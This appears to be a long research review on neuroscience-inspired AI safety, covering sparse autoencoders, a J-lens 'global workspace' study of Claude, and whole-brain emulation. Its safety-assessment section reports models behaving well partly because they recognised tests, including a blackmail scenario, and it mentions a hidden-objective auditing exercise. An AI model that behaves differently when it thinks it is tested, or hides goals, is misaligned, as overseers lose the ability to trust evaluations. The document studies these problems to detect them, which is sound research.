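Here *x* is a small patch of a picture, written as a list of pixel values. Each column of *D* is a feature, and *a* lists how much of each feature to use. The first term is the squared error when the features are added up to rebuild the patch. The second adds up the sizes of the numbers in *a*, and λ sets how heavily that sum is penalized. (Olshausen and Field tried several penalties, and this one is now the best known.) The program adjusted *a* for each patch and *D* over many patches. It learned 192 features from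 photographs of natural scenes, and most of them looked like the stripes that V1 neurons respond to most strongly, although it had not been programmed to look for stripes.

The same loss can separate overlapping patterns in a language model. In an invented example, a poem adds 3 and 4 to the activations of two units, and French text adds 4 and −3, so a French poem produces 7 and 1. We can describe these activations unit by unit, or with a "poem" feature (0.6, 0.8) and a "French" feature (0.8, −0.6). Both descriptions are exact, so only the second term of the loss differs. The table gives that term's value when λ is 1.

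| Text | Activations | Penalty, described by units | Penalty, described by features |
|---|---|---|---|
| English poem | 3, 4 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 5 |
| French prose | 4, −3 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 5 |
| French poem | 7, 1 | 7 + 1 = 8 | 5 + 5 = 10 |

With ten English poems, ten pieces of French prose and one French poem, the penalty is 110 for the features and 148 for the units, so the program selects the features. With one English poem, one piece of French prose and ten French poems, the penalty is still 110 for the features but only 94 for the units, so the program selects the units. The method therefore finds the right features only if they rarely occur together.

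The penalty also makes the program understate how strong a feature is. For the English poem, a value of 4.5 instead of 5 gives an error of 0.25 and a penalty of 4.5. The total of 4.75 is lower than the total of 5 for the correct value, so the program produces a value that is slightly too low. Several later versions use other penalties to avoid this.

Sparse autoencoders apply the idea to large models. Olshausen and Field's program had to search for the best *a* for every patch, which would take too long for billions of words. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to calculate *a* in one step. It usually has many more features than the model has units. Trenton Bricken and colleagues (2023) used one to split 512 units of a tiny language model into thousands of features, including ones for Arabic script and DNA sequences. Templeton's team found the bridge pattern with a similar method.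 Their largest autoencoder had 34 million features, but about 65% of them were never active in a large sample of text.

### The results of 2025

By 2025, researchers had begun to ask whether sparse autoencoder features were useful for anything simpler methods couldn't do. Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the features on detecting harmful requests. An ordinary linear probe did almost perfectly, even on unfamiliar kinds of request, while probes that used autoencoder features did clearly worse on the unfamiliar kinds. The team decided to put less effort into sparse autoencoders.

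Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues compared the two kinds of probe on 113 datasets, including under conditions where they expected features to help, such as scarce data and wrong labels. The probes that used features did better on some datasets but had no consistent advantage. In *AxBench*, Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues found that asking a model to write about a topic changed its output more effectively than steering with features.

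Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, and a standard automatic test rated many of the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained models. A random network still preserves some of the structure of its input text, so a feature that responds to a recognisable kind of text does not prove that the model has learned anything about that kind of text.

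Defenders of the method replied that the comparisons had misused it. Kenny Peng and colleagues argued that sparse autoencoders are for discovering concepts nobody has thought of, and that a probe will naturally do better when researchers already have labelled examples. Dana Arad and colleagues found that many features respond to a topic without affecting what the model says about it. Steering only with features that did affect the output improved the results two- to threefold.

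Discovery matters more for safety, because nobody can train a probe for a problem they haven't imagined. The evidence that autoencoders are good at discovery comes mostly from case studies. In an exercise at Anthropic in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden objective. Three teams found it, and sparse autoencoders helped, but those teams could also search the training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and it failed. A fairer test would give two teams the same data but only one the autoencoder.

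### The microprocessor study

All these methods can produce plausible results about a system that nobody understands. To test whether they lead to correct conclusions, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) tried them on a system that engineers understand completely. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, they simulated the MOS 6502, a 3,510-transistor chip used in early home computers, running the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

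They disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game would still start. In 1,565 cases this made no difference, and in 1,560 it stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game, because each did a simple job, such as helping to add two digits, that this game happened to need when the others didn't. A researcher could have mistaken some of these for "*Donkey Kong* transistors".

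Jonas and Kording also recorded every transistor. Some transistors had neat tuning curves for the brightness of the pixel on the screen, though their function had little directly to do with it. Averaging the activity of whole regions produced rhythms like those in brains. A method for summarising the activity of all the transistors identified the chip's clock signal, but did not show how the chip fetches an instruction and carries it out. Jonas and Kording concluded that better data alone would not produce understanding, and recommended testing analysis methods on systems whose workings are already known.

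Jonas and Kording had complete access to their chip, as AI researchers do to their networks. They had the full wiring diagram and noise-free recordings, and could disable any part exactly, so having complete access does not weaken their lesson. The chip was in one respect an easier case, because engineers had designed it in separate parts with definite functions, and a trained network may have no such parts.

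More informative experiments help. Checking whether a game starts has only two possible results, and many different explanations predict the same one. AI researchers can instead replace one concept with another inside a model and predict exactly how its answer should change. A wrong explanation is unlikely to predict that change correctly. Researchers can also follow the advice to test their methods where the answer is already known. David Lindner and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, which converts a human-written program into the weights of a network built like a language model, so that researchers can check whether their methods recover the program.

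### Looking for a global workspace

The most ambitious recent attempt to use a theory of the brain in interpretability relied on this kind of replacement. The brain runs many specialised processes at once, such as recognising faces and keeping balance, mostly outside awareness. According to global workspace theory, proposed by the psychologist Bernard Baars in 1988, information becomes conscious when it enters a space of limited capacity that all these processes can read from. A person can then talk about it, hold it in mind and reason with it. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed this into a theory about neurons with long connections across the cortex.

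Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. They started from the fact that people can report what is in the workspace. A language model passes a long list of numbers, *h*, through its layers, and converts the final version into a probability for each possible next word. The team calculated how a tiny change to *h* in a middle layer would affect the final version, now or later in the text, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

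*J* = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*(middle)

Combining *J* with the model's own conversion from numbers to words gives one pattern for each word in the vocabulary. When the "spider" pattern is present, the model is generally more likely to say "spider" at some point. The team called this tool the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. J-space is their name for everything that can be made by adding together a small number of these patterns, usually at most 25.

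The J-lens was built to find what a model might say, and it did. The team also tested whether the model used these patterns to reason silently. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "8", and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the team replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6". Across 50 such questions with randomly chosen replacements, the swap produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in the smallest model and 70% in the two larger ones.

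The team then found patterns for concepts without using the J-lens, and split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of the pattern's variance in the first test below and 10% to 15% in the second.

| What the team exchanged | New item became one of the model's top five answers when asked to name what it was thinking of | Model gave the new answer to a two-step question |
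|---|---|---|
| J-lens patterns | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Part of the concept outside it | 5% | 28% |

When the team prevented the part outside from changing the J-space later on, its 28% fell to 6%.

Another experiment shows why researchers should not rely on decoding alone. The team gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's internal representations. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. It still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it still detected an inserted French sentence. The lens found "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks, but only some of them depended on it. A probe would have detected the language every time without showing which tasks used it.

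Removing the ten most active J-lens patterns at every word had a similarly selective effect. The strongest version reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but barely affected judgements of whether a text was positive or negative. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

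### What the disputes are about

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains three separate assessments that Anthropic invited. Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark but list several differences from the brain. The human workspace keeps information active through loops between regions, whereas a language model's layers run in one direction. The brain probably has special cells for its workspace, while the J-space uses the same units as the rest of the model. The J-space also held about 25 active patterns at a time, compared with the usual estimate of three or four items for human working memory, though many of those patterns are near-synonyms and may amount to about six ideas.

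In the brain, a stimulus near the threshold of awareness either triggers a sudden, widespread response, called "ignition", or fades away. Dehaene and Naccache asked for a test of this effect. Gurnee's team blended the names of two countries in different proportions. Activity in the early layers reflected those proportions, but from about 38% of the way through the model, it switched sharply to one country or the other. This resembles ignition, although a network trained to choose between words might settle on one interpretation for other reasons.

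In the same collection, Patrick Butlin and colleagues accept that the model has a privileged set of representations that it can report and reason with. They are less sure that these form one connected system. The representations might influence the rest of the model through many unrelated routes, and look like a group only because the J-lens selects for influence on words. Also, a workspace that connects separate processes is central to the original theory, but the model has no clearly separate processes to connect.

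Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters. He replicated the results on translation between languages and, weakly, those on reporting a concept. He did not replicate the results on planning a rhyme or on arithmetic, which he thinks may be due to mistakes in the replication or to the weaker model. On two-step factual questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. That could happen if the patterns for "France" and "Paris" overlap so much that changing one partly changes the other. In Claude, however, Gurnee's team found that swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answer, which is hard to explain by overlap. Nanda was convinced that models have some kind of working memory, but had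 no strong opinion on whether to call it a global workspace.

The word "conscious" has caused most of the public argument. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has subjective experience. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* objects that the J-space is an unfalsifiable way to track consciousness, because the method starts from what a model can put into words. This is a serious objection to using the J-space as a measure of experience, but it does not affect the evidence about reasoning. That evidence was falsifiable, since exchanging "spider" for "ant" could easily have left the answer at 8.

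### Use in safety assessments

Developers have begun to use interpretability to help decide whether a model is safe to release. These decisions are difficult partly because a model may behave well when it recognises a test. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic's researchers found internal patterns associated with artificial or suspicious situations and suppressed them. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests, so its good results had partly depended on recognising them. Ordinary testing could not have revealed this unless the model had mentioned its suspicion.

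Gurnee and colleagues report similar results with the J-lens. In a test that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space even when the model wrote nothing similar. Removing them led to harmful behaviour that had not occurred before. Nanda finds the appearance of these words fairly persuasive but is more cautious about the removal result. Suppressing "fake" also makes the model less likely to write the word, and not writing that the scenario seems fake may itself change the model's behaviour.

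Nanda expects the J-lens to be most useful for suggesting explanations that investigators can then check in other ways. For example, when the model read fabricated search results, the lens showed "injection" and "fraud". This suggested that the model took the results for a prompt injection, which is text planted to give a model hidden instructions. Nanda says he would not have thought of that explanation on first reading. It is much less informative when the lens shows nothing suspicious. The J-lens has patterns only for single vocabulary items, so it can miss any concept that takes several, and the Spanish experiment shows that a good deal of processing doesn't pass through the J-space. The lens could therefore show no suspicious words even if the model had learned a harmful habit that runs automatically.

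The team also trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even without interruptions, and mostly reverted when the team removed the related patterns from the J-space. This is promising for specification but complicates assurance. If training can fill the J-space with words like "honest", developers will need another way to check that the model is honest.

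### How much of this came from neuroscience

Some of these methods owe more to neuroscience than others. Sparse autoencoders come directly from sparse coding, and AlKhamissi's team took their localiser from Fedorenko's experiments. Ablation and probes resemble lesions and decoding, but an engineer who wants to know what a component does would think of removing it without knowing about lesion studies. The J-lens refines the logit lens, an earlier tool from AI research that reads a middle layer as if it were the last. Gurnee's team found that the logit lens captures much of the same structure, though less reliably. Mineault and colleagues suspect that AI researchers may already have absorbed many of the useful insights from neuroscience.

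Neuroscience may now have more to offer in the design of experiments. Dehaene and Naccache suggested adapting a test in which people must avoid the first response that comes to mind. Gurnee's team gave the model a passage that hinted at France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and asked it either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing the "France" pattern from the early part of the workspace hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it fail to avoid France about five times as often. Testing only whether the model could name the country would have missed this effect.

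## Simulating whole animals and whole brains

Researchers who borrow one feature of the brain, such as its rewards or its representations, have to decide which features matter for safety. Two proposals in the roadmap would avoid much of that choice by copying a whole animal, and eventually a whole person. Researchers can already use a fly's wiring to predict the results of many experiments on its feeding and grooming circuits, and they can make simulated rats and flies move realistically. But nobody has reproduced any animal's full range of behaviour, and the largest detailed map of a mouse's brain covers about 0.2% of it.

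### Two routes to a copy

An **embodied digital twin** learns from recordings of an animal. Researchers would build one in four steps:

1. Record the animal's neural activity and behaviour in conditions that are as varied as possible.
2. Train a network to predict each moment from the preceding ones, much as a language model predicts the next word.
3. Build a virtual body from scans of a real one, and place it in software that simulates gravity, friction and contact.
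4. Let the network control the body, and train it further on situations that the recordings missed.

Incomplete recordings might be enough to simulate a brain, because neurons often fire together, which means their activity varies along fewer independent dimensions than there are neurons. Mineault and colleagues estimate about 30 dimensions in the worm *C. elegans*, hundreds in the larval zebrafish, and between 10,000 and 1 million in the mouse. The true numbers may be higher, because the estimates rise with the number of neurons recorded and are limited by how much the animal does.

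A **biophysically detailed model** starts from the brain's parts instead. Researchers take the wiring from a connectome and the electrical properties of neurons from other experiments, then calculate the activity these should produce. If the parts are right, the model should behave like the animal without being trained to imitate it.

In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) call a model a simulation if it produces the same outputs as a brain, and an emulation if it also produces them through the same internal causes. A language model trained on a woman's diary may write convincingly in her style, but if asked about a childhood event the diary leaves out, it will probably give a made-up answer. An emulation of her brain would remember the event or report that it couldn't. By this standard, most embodied digital twins are simulations, and they are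 most likely to go wrong in situations their recordings don't cover.

### Why an emulated person might be safer than other AI

Mineault and colleagues take three reasons from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The first is that people have long experience of understanding each other, so they could predict what an emulated person would do, and the emulation could understand them. This may fail if the emulation runs much faster than a brain. At 1,000 times the speed, it would live through a year in under nine hours, so a supervisor who left overnight would return to someone who had had another year to think and plan. Developers could limit the speed, but that would remove much of the reason for building the emulation.

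Bostrom also expects an emulation to inherit human values, but it could equally inherit aggression and a desire for power. An emulation that could copy itself might escape the laws and the balance of power that help keep people decent.

His remaining reason is that emulation would be easier to foresee. Emulation requires huge investments in microscopes and recording equipment, whereas a single clever idea could suddenly speed up other kinds of AI. However, emulation could arrive sooner than expected if rough simulations helped researchers build better ones.

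None of these objections rules out emulation, because it only has to be safer than the alternatives. Mineault and colleagues mention a workshop whose participants thought emulation was potentially the most useful contribution neuroscience could make to AI safety, and also the least feasible.

Embodied digital twins are more feasible, but Bostrom's reasons apply less well to them because they copy less of the brain. Mineault and colleagues hope that requiring a design to fit brain data and control a body would rule out a larger share of unsafe designs than of safe ones. Suppose 1,000 possible designs are intelligent and 10 of them are safe. If these requirements rule out 900 designs but none of the safe ones, a design chosen at random from the rest has a 10% chance of being safe, up from 1%. If they rule out safe and unsafe designs in equal proportion, the chance stays at 1%. Nobody knows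 which case is more realistic.

### What the working models have matched

The table lists some of the main models. Researchers built those in the first and fourth rows from the wiring of a nervous system, and trained the others on behaviour or recorded activity.

| Animal and team | Size | Data | What the model matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, Zhao and colleagues (2024) | 136 neurons and 96 muscles | Wiring, cell properties and recorded activity | Electrical responses of five neurons, correlations between neurons, zigzag crawling |
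| Zebrafish, Liu and colleagues (2024) | A simplified circuit and a seven-part body | Recordings of 3,070 neurons in 12 fish | Swimming to hold position in moving water |
| Zebrafish, Immer and colleagues (2025) | Activity of about 70,000 neurons, no body | Two hours of recording from one fish | Brain activity a short time ahead |
| Fly, Shiu and colleagues (2024) | About 127,400 neurons, no body | Wiring and predicted neurotransmitters | 91% of 164 experimental tests |
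| Fly, Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) | An artificial network and a 67-part body | Movements of real flies | Walking, flight and rapid turns |
| Rat, Aldarondo and colleagues (2024) | An artificial network and a realistic body | Movements of real rats | Movements, and patterns of activity in brain areas that control them |

The virtual rat is the best example of an embodied digital twin so far. Diego Aldarondo and colleagues trained its network to imitate the movements of real rats, then compared the network's activity with recordings from the rats' brains. The two were similar, even though the team had not trained the network on those recordings. The network's activity also predicted the neurons' activity better than measurements of the movements did, so the similarity was not just a result of both systems tracking the same motion. But the network received the movements it had to copy and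 did not have to decide where to go or why, and those decisions matter most for safety.

Liu's team put their fish circuit into a swimming robot, which held its position in moving water using only vision. This is good evidence that they understood the circuit, but it covers only one reflex.

Predicting the activity of a whole nervous system is harder. Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Doubling the data divided the error by 1.57. If the length of a good prediction is inversely proportional to the error, extending it from 20 time steps to 180 takes about 4.9 doublings (1.57^4.9 ≈ 9), or roughly 30 times as much data. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this would require recordings from about 8,400 worms, and the predictions would cover only about two minutes.

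The model by Immer's team also did worse at predicting further ahead. Training it first on two other fish did not help, which is discouraging for any plan to combine partial recordings from many people into one model, although this was only one attempt.

A model trained only on recordings can also get causes wrong. If a neuron always fires when a fly turns, the recordings don't show whether the neuron causes the turn or responds to it. Cowley and colleagues (2024) addressed this by silencing 23 types of visual neuron, one type at a time, in courting male flies. When they trained their network on the behaviour of a fly with a silenced type, they switched off the matching unit. Although they trained the network only on behaviour, its units' activity correlated at 0.35 with the responses of real neurons. The correlation is modest, but it shows how experiments that interfere with the brain can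 provide information missing from recordings alone.

### A fly brain built from its wiring

Philip Shiu and colleagues used a very simple model of a neuron, called leaky integrate-and-fire. Each neuron has a voltage that drifts back to a resting level. When another neuron fires, the voltage changes by

number of synapses × sign × *w*

The sign is positive if the other neuron is excitatory and negative if it is inhibitory, and *w* is the same for every connection in the brain. The neuron fires when its voltage passes a threshold.

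In an invented example, *w* is 0.3 and the threshold is 7 above rest. Neuron A excites the target through 20 synapses and adds 6, which is too little to make it fire. If neuron B fires at nearly the same time and adds 3 through 10 synapses, the total is 9 and the target fires. If neuron C also inhibits the target through 8 synapses, the total falls to 6.6 and the target does not fire.

The team fitted only one number, *w*, adjusting it until activating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second made a neuron that extends the fly's mouthpart fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. They then used the model to predict which neurons would respond to different tastes and what silencing or activating particular neurons would do, and checked the predictions in real flies. A 91% success rate is impressive for a model in which every neuron has the same electrical properties. But feeding and grooming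 are a favourable test, because they depend on innate circuits that differ little between flies. The simulated neurons were also silent unless activated, unlike those of a living fly.

In March 2026, the start-up Eon Systems connected a model based on Shiu's to a virtual body. According to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, a co-founder called it the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors". Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026) explains that every 15 milliseconds, the software turns events such as dust on the antennae into input for particular sensory neurons. The software also reads a few output neurons, two of which control turning, one forward speed and one the mouthpart.

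The claim goes further than the evidence. The wiring diagram Eon used stops at the neck and leaves out the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so the detailed coordination of the legs had to come from something other than the mapped wiring. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* also notes that Eon had released its brain model but not the new part, the link to the body.

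A newer connectome of a male fly, with about 166,000 neurons, does include the nerve cord. After its release in September 2026, enthusiasts posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose source he could find and concluded that most did not cover the full path from sensing to acting. The creator of the fly that plays Beat Saber, a rhythm game, acknowledged that the fly had overtrained on one track and made little use of what it saw. Other projects added a flexible controller that could have learned the task without the connectome. Training the same systems with shuffled wiring would show whether the connectome contributed anything.

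### What a connectome leaves out

Without synapse strengths, a model can easily make wrong predictions. In the example above, if A's synapses were half as strong as the model assumed, A and B together would add only 6 and the target would not fire. A connectome also omits the delay at each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron.

Another gap is neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and many small proteins called neuropeptides that change how whole circuits respond. In 2023, Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took different routes from those the wiring suggested, partly because neurons also release chemicals outside their synapses. Researchers have had the worm's complete connectome since 1986, yet the best simulations still reproduce only a small part of its behaviour.

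Shiu's model also lacks plasticity, so its connections never change with experience. An emulated person without plasticity would be worse off than Henry Molaison, who could at least learn new motor skills.

Mineault and colleagues doubt that anyone could measure the properties of every cell and synapse in one brain. They suggest measuring a sample of each cell type and using machine learning to estimate the rest from the connectome. An emulation of a particular person might then have that person's wiring but cell properties typical of each cell type, and nobody knows how much of the person's character it would preserve.

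Learning how a brain's wiring produces its activity requires data on both from the same animal. The MICrONS project (2025) collected these data for a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. The team recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the mouse was alive, then mapped the wiring of a volume containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. People have checked the tracing of only a small fraction of those neurons.

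A connectome can also help researchers choose further experiments. A fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons and so nearly 20 billion ordered pairs, far too many to test. Only about 0.01% of those pairs, or about 2 million, share a synapse. If unconnected neurons have little direct effect on each other, researchers would only need to test the connected pairs, though the worm's chemical signals are a reason to doubt that assumption.

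### The cost of mapping a human brain

Mineault and colleagues calculate that mapping a human brain in ten years would take about 50,000 electron microscopes. At the fastest reported speed, four microscopes could image a cubic millimetre in 5 weeks, or 20 microscope-weeks. A human brain has a volume of about 1.3 million cubic millimetres, so imaging it would take 26 million microscope-weeks, which is 50,000 microscopes running for 520 weeks.

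Correcting the results has cost even more than imaging. Software traces each neuron through the slices, but people have to proofread its work for mistakes. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and proofreading it another $7–21 billion. Mineault and colleagues extrapolate to $20–59 trillion for a human brain, which is about 3,000 times as large.

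Zanichelli and colleagues report that better software has brought the cost of proofreading down to about that of imaging, at least for volumes of a cubic millimetre. If this held for a whole mouse brain, the total would fall to $400–600 million. But for a human brain, imaging alone would still cost $600–900 billion at the Wellcome rate, however cheap proofreading became. They also report that the cost per neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 for larval zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of a larval fish.

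Mineault and colleagues see more hope in optical microscopes, which are much cheaper. Ordinary light cannot resolve a synapse, so researchers would first soak the brain in a gel that swells and pulls the tissue apart evenly. They would also have each neuron produce its own random combination of proteins as a barcode. If software lost track of a thin fibre, it could find the continuation by matching the barcode, and people would have much less to correct.

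By one estimate that Mineault and colleagues cite, a mouse connectome might then cost $7 million, or about $16 million per cubic centimetre, after an initial investment of $10 million. Better lasers and barcodes might reduce the cost another 20-fold, to about $0.8 million per cubic centimetre, or roughly $1 billion for the 1,300 cubic centimetres of a human brain. Mineault and colleagues think a price below $1 billion could be possible within ten years. Researchers have demonstrated several of the steps separately, but the estimate depends on the steps working together across a whole brain and on barcodes making human proofreading unnecessary. It also covers only the map, not the missing information about cells and synapses. Putting barcodes into a human brain would also be difficult, because researchers usually add them by genetically modifying a living animal.

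Estimates of the cost of a human connectome therefore range from under $1 billion to $59 trillion. The low end weakens Bostrom's argument that people would see emulation coming, because many companies could afford a billion-dollar project, and it would be easier to hide than one that costs trillions.

The amount of computation an emulation requires depends on how much detail it needs. Simulating one second of activity in 30,000 to 50,000 highly detailed neurons takes about 500 hours on a single processor core. At that rate, one second of a human brain would take at least 860 million core-hours. Supercomputers have already run networks of simplified neurons at about the scale of a human brain, though without a real person's wiring. Simplification may be acceptable for some purposes. One model of mouse V1 has 230,000 neurons, about 50,000 of them highly detailed, and a version made entirely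 of simple neurons gave consistent results.

Smaller brains are a more realistic goal. An online summary of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* suggests that faithful models of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and bees, might be possible within the decade for a few hundred million dollars. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human emulation as "likely a few decades away". Eon's plan to emulate a mouse by 2028 looks unrealistic, since Wellcome expected that the imaging alone would take 20 electron microscopes about five years.

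### How to judge a copy

Sandberg and Bostrom defined a successful simulation as one that predicts the state of the brain and body at every later time, within a set error. Over long periods, this standard is probably too strict even for a perfect model, because small errors grow. If an error of 0.01 millimetres in the position of a paw doubles every tenth of a second, it reaches about 10 millimetres after one second. Researchers can therefore test exact predictions only over short periods, as weather forecasters do. For longer periods, they can check whether the model does the same kinds of things as the animal, about as often.

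The embodied Turing test, which Anthony Zador and others proposed, is a check of this second kind. A judge watches a real animal and a virtual one in a virtual environment and tries to tell them apart. A virtual beaver has to behave like a beaver, even in surroundings it wasn't trained in, but it doesn't have to match exactly what a particular beaver did next.

A model could pass both tests and still be dangerous. Short-range prediction mostly measures accuracy in ordinary moments, because there are so many of them. A model that correctly predicted 99.9% of a bookkeeper's actions could be wrong every time she had an opportunity to steal. The embodied Turing test measures realism rather than good conduct. Real people sometimes cheat when nobody is watching, so a virtual person who did the same would be more convincing.

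Neither test can cover the situations that matter most, such as when an emulation can copy itself or think 1,000 times faster than everybody around it. No human has been in those situations, so researchers have no recordings to compare with the emulation, and judges don't know how a person would normally behave in them.

Tests that interfere with the model provide stronger evidence. Researchers can silence the same neurons in an animal and its model and compare the effects, as Shiu's team did. A model that passes many such tests is more likely to work by the same mechanisms as the brain, and therefore to stay accurate in unfamiliar conditions. But even a perfect copy of a person would act as that person would, which may not be safe.

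### The moral status of an emulated person

If an emulation is faithful enough to have a person's values, it may also be able to suffer. Many philosophers think that mental states depend on how a system works rather than what it is made of, which implies that a complete emulation would have experiences. John Searle disagreed, and compared a simulated mind to a simulated storm, which doesn't make anyone wet. Anders Sandberg argued in 2014 that researchers should assume, as a precaution, that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original. For an emulated mouse, that would mean avoiding or blocking simulated pain.

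Mineault states firmly that today's virtual fly brains are not conscious. This is reasonable given how much they leave out, but the argument will weaken as the models improve. Zanichelli and colleagues leave ethics and consciousness out of their technical report, and the memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* also sets moral status aside. Moral status still affects whether emulation is a practical route to safe AI, because common safety measures could be serious wrongs if the system were a person. Developers might test thousands of copies in frightening situations, confine them, edit out their aggression and delete the ones that misbehaved.

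The donor's consent would not fully solve this. Current methods of mapping a connectome destroy the brain, so the donor would be dead before the emulation started. She could agree to the scan beforehand, but each copy might later object to its treatment. Bostrom's first two reasons would apply better to more faithful copies, which would also have more reason to resist being confined or deleted.

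## Whether neuroscience can help in time, and whether it also speeds up AI

A safety method is useful only if it is ready before the systems that need it. Emulating a person may take decades, and most of the other proposals depend on brain recordings, which are growing far more slowly than AI. Some proposals can go ahead without new recordings, including interpretability, which is also the most relevant to the failures that AI agents showed in 2026. Discoveries about the brain could also make AI more capable before they make it safer.

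### Two sets of growth rates

Neuroscientists measure their progress partly by how many neurons they can record at once. Ian Stevenson estimated that this number doubles every 7 years with electrodes, later revising that to 6. Mineault and colleagues updated the trend by using a language model to search 44,000 abstracts and the most promising papers for large recordings. They checked the results by hand and added them to earlier databases. From 151 papers, they estimated a doubling time of 5.2 years for electrodes and 1.6 years for imaging. At these rates, the number of neurons recorded at once would grow about 4-fold in ten years with electrodes and 76-fold with imaging.

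The computing power used to train leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. It published its latest results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

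| Quantity | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded at once with electrodes | 5.2 years | 1.14 times | 3.8 times |
| Neurons recorded at once with imaging | 1.6 years | 1.5 times | 76 times |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 9 months | 2.5 times | About 10,000 times |
| Computing power used to train leading language models | 5.2 months | 5 times | About 10 million times |
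| Length of tasks that AI models complete | 3.6 months | 10 times | Too uncertain to project |

The ten-year figures for AI assume that current trends continue, which they may not. Epoch AI calculates that training runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and that leading models will reach this limit around 2027. The length of runs has grown 1.4-fold a year, so if runs stopped getting longer, annual growth in training compute would fall from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold. At that rate, training compute would still grow more than 300,000-fold in ten years.

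The figures for task length are more disputed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear success criteria. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work is messier. He cites internal OpenAI data showing that the length of research tasks that models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

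The trend on METR's own tasks seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, although the task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. METR (2026) found a slower doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, but even at that rate the time horizon grows 3.6-fold a year, more than twice the rate for imaging.

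### How much growth neuroscience needs

To be useful, neuroscience has to produce a particular result before a particular kind of AI system exists, but it doesn't have to grow as fast as AI. For example, improving the shared core of a sensory digital twin from 50% to 80% explained variance might take a hundred times as many neurons, each recorded for a hundred times as long. A single recording would include that many neurons after about 11 years at the growth rate for imaging, or 35 years at the rate for electrodes. Pooling data from many animals could shorten the wait.

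Recording every neuron in a living human brain is not feasible on these trends. Mineault and colleagues expect electrode recordings of 10,000 neurons to be common by 2035. Getting from there to 86 billion would take 23 doublings, or about 120 years at the current rate. They think a well-funded effort could reduce the doubling time for electrodes to two years, so that the number of neurons recorded would grow 32-fold in a decade instead of 4-fold. The imaging trend may overstate future progress, because recording more neurons can mean a weaker signal from each.

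### Whether AI can speed up neuroscience

AI has already made some neuroscience faster. Better software has cut the cost of proofreading connectomes, and digital twins let researchers test far more images than an animal could view. AI use is also spreading through biology generally. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using language models, nearly as many as acknowledge using specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. But this figure doesn't measure how much time the researchers saved.

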